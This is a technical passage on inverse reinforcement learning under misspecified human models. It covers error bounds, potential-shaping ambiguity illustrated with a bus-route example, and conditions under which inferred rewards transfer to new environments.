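The divergence is averaged over the states the person visits under their true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action bends downwards as the reward numbers change. The condition, called strong log-concavity, requires c to be above zero everywhere.

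With unlimited data, the learner's chosen reward fits the behaviour at least as well as the true reward does, and the true reward's fit falls short of perfect by exactly the divergence. The two fits therefore differ by no more than the divergence. If the fit worsens quickly away from the best reward, the true reward must be close to the learner's. This argument requires the fit to worsen quickly only under the learner's model, which researchers can inspect. The published proof also imposes this condition on the real person and drops a term on the mistaken assumption that it is never negative, but the bound still holds.

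Suppose a loaf is worth 2 more to someone than a book. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that they take the loaf 88 per cent of the time, but they take it only 80 per cent of the time. The divergence between their actual choices and the model's predictions is 0.027. If the learner considers differences in value from −3 to 3, c is 0.045 and the theorem limits the error to 1.08. The learner infers a difference of 1.39, an error of 0.61. If it considers differences from −6 to 6, c falls to 0.0025 and the limit rises to 4.6, although the inferred difference is the same. The guarantee weakens when the learner considers differences so large that people would almost never err, because their choices then barely change as the difference grows.

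Log-concavity fails when two very different rewards make the same action attractive. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up from the centre is best if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could have either kind of reward, and a slight error in the model may change which one the learner infers.

The paper also bounds the divergence for two particular biases. For someone with false beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most

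2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (error in the believed transitions)

A similar formula covers people who discount the future too steeply. Both bounds are linear, but the multiplier can be very large. It is 100,000 on the paper's grids, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98.

#### Tests with simulated and real people

The experiments were more encouraging than one would expect from the multiplier. On the grids, simulated people could head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a nearby square worth 1, and the learner had to infer only the value of the goal. Some people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were myopic. The reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The results were similar in a version of *Lunar Lander* where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players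 who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before reaching pads off to one side. The researchers gave the learner models that mixed this human policy with a nearly optimal one in different proportions. The learner located the pad more accurately as the human share increased.

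This test is mild. Each model in the series was built to be closer to the human policy than the one before, whereas a real improvement may correct one bias and leave another that used to offset it. The simulated person was a network trained on ten people's pooled play, which may have smoothed out individual habits. In every experiment, the learner had to infer only a single number.

That last restriction matters a great deal. If the learner allows a separate reward for every action in every state, it can add a potential to the states, as in the formula from the start of this subject, without changing the Boltzmann or soft policy. Because this change doesn't affect the fit, c is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful for learners who already know the form of the reward and need to infer only a few weights.

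### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and unlimited data. They ask which differences between the assumed and real planners still leave the learner with a reward it can use in the same environment. A usable reward could be one that has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, one that ranks all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a robot cannot carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

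They first work out what each model would leave undetermined if it were exactly right. With a Boltzmann model, one cannot infer whether a potential has been added to the reward, or how the reward is divided among the possible results of an action. If a bus reaches the library half the time and breaks down otherwise, a reward of 4 for arriving and 0 for a breakdown is equivalent to a reward of 2 either way. Neither ambiguity changes the ranking of policies in that environment. A model of perfect optimality reveals less, because it shows which actions are best but not how the rest compare.

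The next table gives the errors that each model tolerates.

| Assumed planner | People for whom the best policies come out right | People for whom the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only those who fit the model | None, except in trivial environments |
| Boltzmann with a fixed β | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational people with any β |
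| Soft (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | People who fit the model with any degree of randomness |

The middle row is the most useful. A Boltzmann learner always infers that a person's most frequent action in a state is the best one there. If that is true of the person, the learner gets the best policy right, even if the person's mistakes don't follow an exponential formula. But the myopic person with the book reward usually steps away from the library when they start on the doorstep, so a Boltzmann learner will get the wrong answer about them however much data it has.

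With unlimited data, a wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which changes the reward's size but not the ranking. However, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does real harm when feedback is scarce.

A learner can infer the wrong rewards even when the person's behaviour and the learner's assumptions each follow a standard model. The soft Bellman equation, which Reddy and colleagues used, describes someone who acts as if having more options were valuable in itself. Suppose one shop sells a single loaf worth 1 and another sells three loaves worth 0.5 each. With β at 1, the soft value of the second shop is 0.5 + ln 3, or about 1.6, so the person goes there 65 per cent of the time. An ordinary Boltzmann learner infers that each of those three loaves is worth 0.6 more than the single loaf, when each is actually worth 0.5 less.

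Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, however small the error. The linear bounds in the earlier paper seem to contradict this mainly because they allow fewer rewards. If the reward can be any function, some reward always turns a slight error about the dynamics into a reversal of what the person wants. No such reward is available when the reward has only one unknown number and the fit is sufficiently curved.

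They criticise the earlier paper for measuring error by the distance between reward numbers. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for bread are very close by that measure, but they lead to opposite behaviour. Their own measure removes potentials and other undetectable differences, rescales the rewards to a common size, then compares them. It gives 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, and small values guarantee a small loss. The criticism is fair, but for a learner with a handful of meaningful weights, the distance between the weights may still be a reasonable guide.

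### A reward that works on only one timetable

Now suppose the learner has exactly the right planner. A person lives on a bus route with three stops: home, the bakery and the library. The red bus goes from home to the bakery, then the library and back home. The green bus goes the opposite way. At each step the person collects the reward for their current stop and boards one of the buses. A reward one step later counts half as much.

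The person's true reward is 0 at home, 1 at the bakery and 3 at the library. Their best plan is to take the green bus from home to the library and then shuttle between the library and the bakery. The learner infers a different reward, which adds a potential of 8 to the library. This adds 4, which is 8 discounted by half, to the reward for taking any bus to the library, and subtracts 8 from the reward for being at the library.

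| Stop and bus | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home, red | 0 | 0 |
| Home, green | 0 | 4 |
| Bakery, red | 1 | 5 |
| Bakery, green | 1 | 1 |
| Library, either bus | 3 | −5 |

The extra reward and the penalty cancel out, so the two reward functions lead to identical behaviour, including the same mix of mistakes at any β.

Then the bus company swaps the routes of the red and green buses. Under the true reward, the person should use the opposite colours and keep visiting the library. A robot that maximises the inferred reward instead takes the green bus from home to the bakery for a reward of 4, then the red bus back home for a reward of 5, and never visits the library. Starting from home, it collects a true discounted reward of 0.67, when 2.33 was possible.

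The robot goes wrong because the inferred reward is for boarding a particular bus. If the 4 had been for arriving at the library, it would have moved with the route, and the potential would have cancelled as before. Learners often average a reward over the results of each action, as in the table, and those averages are based on the old timetable.

A change in patience can cause the same failure. If the colours stay as they were but the robot uses a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the extra 4 no longer makes up for the penalty of 8, and the robot again shuttles between home and the bakery. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If either the dynamics or the discount factor changes, the standard models cannot guarantee a usable reward, except where the person's actions make no difference and the discount factor is therefore irrelevant.

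### Watching the same person on two timetables

In 2023, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour proved that a reward gives exactly the right behaviour throughout a "full-dimensional" set of new dynamics only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. A set is full-dimensional if it includes every sufficiently small variation on some set of transitions. The constant does not affect behaviour because it adds the same amount to the reward for every action.

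A learner can get that far by observing the same person under different dynamics. In the bus example, under the inferred reward, the person would shuttle between home and the bakery after the swap. They go to the library instead, so the learner can rule that reward out. Watching the person on both timetables rules out every potential that differs from stop to stop, leaving only the constant.

Not every pair of environments achieves this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a test that Paul Rolland and colleagues published in 2022:

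rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2 × (number of states) − 1

P₀ and P₁ are tables of the transition probabilities in the two environments, with a row for each action in each state, and E is a table of the same shape that marks which state each row belongs to. The columns of E − γP₀ generate all the potential terms that cannot be detected in the first environment, and the columns of E − γP₁ do the same for the second. Constants can never be detected in either environment, and the rank condition holds when nothing else is undetectable in both. For the two bus timetables, the rank is 5, as required with three stops.

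If the reward can depend only on where the person is, a single environment may be enough. This assumption would have excluded the inferred reward in the table, which assigns different values to the two buses at home. More generally, a potential can go undetected only if all the actions in each state lead to the same average potential. On the bus route, this means all three stops must have the same potential.

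*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler test for rewards of this kind. The test requires the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the person's own policy and I is the identity matrix. It is meant to replace an older condition, which requires a chain of shared starting points to link all the states. In the paper's three-state counterexample, someone in the middle state is equally likely to stay or to move to either end, and can never leave an end. This satisfies the older condition but fails the new one.

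The new test is not sufficient either. If only one bus served the three stops, P − I would have rank 2 and pass, but the person would have no choices to make, so their behaviour would reveal nothing about their reward. A sound test has to check that different actions have different consequences.

### When nearly the right behaviour is not enough

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the person's exact policy in both environments. With a finite number of observations, the learner can only find a reward under which the person looks nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that such a reward can be worthless even if the rank condition holds.

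Their counterexample has two rooms and two actions, with a discount factor of 0.9. The person's true reward is 1 for each step spent in the second room. In the first environment, the next room is random and the actions have no effect on it. In the second environment, one action in the first room slightly changes the odds of the next room, by an amount b. The rank condition holds for any b above zero.

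Suppose the learner infers the exact opposite of the true reward. In the first environment, the person looks optimal under this reversed reward because nothing they do matters. In the second, they look almost optimal because their choices have almost no effect. A learner with limited data therefore has little reason to reject the reversed reward.

In a new environment, the actions do matter. Someone in the first room can stay or leave, but nobody leaves the second room. (The paper's formula for this environment seems to contain a misprint, but its figures fit this version.) A robot with the reversed reward tries to stay in the first room, and loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2 on average. The score includes a small bonus for randomness, which the model assumes people value. The robot starts in the second room half the time, where it can't lose anything. When it starts in the first, it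 loses about 9.6 out of 15.5.

#### Measuring how different two environments are

The rank condition either holds or fails, but it matters how much the two environments differ in which rewards are equivalent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces with more dimensions.

In a simplified picture, perfect data from one environment place the reward somewhere on a line, and the true reward is where the lines from two environments cross. Imperfect data widen each line into a strip. If the strips cross at a wide angle, they overlap only near the true reward. If they are almost parallel, they overlap for a long way, and the learner may end up far from the crossing. The smallest principal angle is always zero because both environments hide constants, so the one that counts is the second smallest, θ₂. Their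 theorem is that, in any new environment,

loss ≤ e / (η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2))

Here e is the most the person seems to lose under the inferred reward in either original environment. The constants η and σ depend on the size of the problem and how randomly the person acts.

For the two bus timetables, θ₂ is about 38 degrees. If the buses swapped routes on only one trip in ten, the rank condition would still hold, but the angle would be 3.6 degrees, and the part of the bound that depends on the angle would be more than 100 times larger. In the counterexample with two rooms, the angle goes to zero as b does.

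The bound is very weak as a practical guarantee. With the standard form of randomness, its multiplier grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and with how far ahead the person looks. For the two rooms, the explicit formula gives a multiplier of more than 10¹⁵, before accounting for the angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound covers the worst case and may be far from tight. The multiplier also grows as the person becomes more consistent, so here too some mistakes help.

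In their experiment, the angle predicted how well the inferred reward transferred. Two simulated people with the same reward crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The learner saw between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. The researchers tested the inferred reward in a south wind, and in still air with the actions reassigned. Stronger winds made the two original environments more different and increased the angle, and the inferred reward transferred better.

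#### Small changes in the dynamics

A reward inferred in one environment can also be good enough in another with similar dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss stays small if the new dynamics are close to the old ones, as measured by the largest principal angle. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however slight, the inferred reward can be as wrong as their measure allows.

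Both are right, because only the first result limits the size of the rewards. Suppose the learner adds a potential of −200 to the library instead of 8. This is still undetectable on the original timetable. But if each bus goes the wrong way on one trip in a hundred, a robot with this reward stops going to the library and shuttles between home and the bakery. The inferred rewards run from −100 to 203, while the true ones run from 0 to 3. Keeping rewards within a plausible range therefore protects against small changes, but not against a complete swap of the routes.

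### What the tasks have to vary

To learn the planner, researchers need to vary the known rewards, as in the earlier coin examples. This also lets them check the property that makes a Boltzmann model safe. They can work out the best action at each stop and see whether the person takes it more often than any other. If so, a simple model may be enough to find the best policy, but if the person regularly prefers a worse action, researchers need to learn the bias.

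To infer a reward that will work in other environments, researchers need to vary the dynamics while the person's preferences stay the same. More observations under the same dynamics cannot resolve the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. Researchers can calculate the principal angles between two environments' potential-shaping spaces from the transition probabilities alone, so they can choose an informative pair of environments before they observe anyone.

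The assumed planner also has to be right in both environments. Suppose the person on the bus route doesn't notice that the colours have changed, so they still take the green bus from home and end up at the bakery. A learner that assumes they know the new timetable will think they are deliberately choosing the same colours at each stop, wherever the buses go. Under the soft model, exactly one reward fits this behaviour on both timetables, up to a constant, so the second timetable removes all the ambiguity. But the inferred reward is wrong, because it gives the person credit for boarding certain buses and none for reaching the library.

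Researchers can detect this mistake by also using known rewards after the swap. They could put coins at the library, tell the person where the coins are, and see which bus the person takes from home. The known-reward tasks should therefore cover each stop under every timetable that the researchers will later use to infer the unknown reward, which means six tasks for three stops and two timetables.
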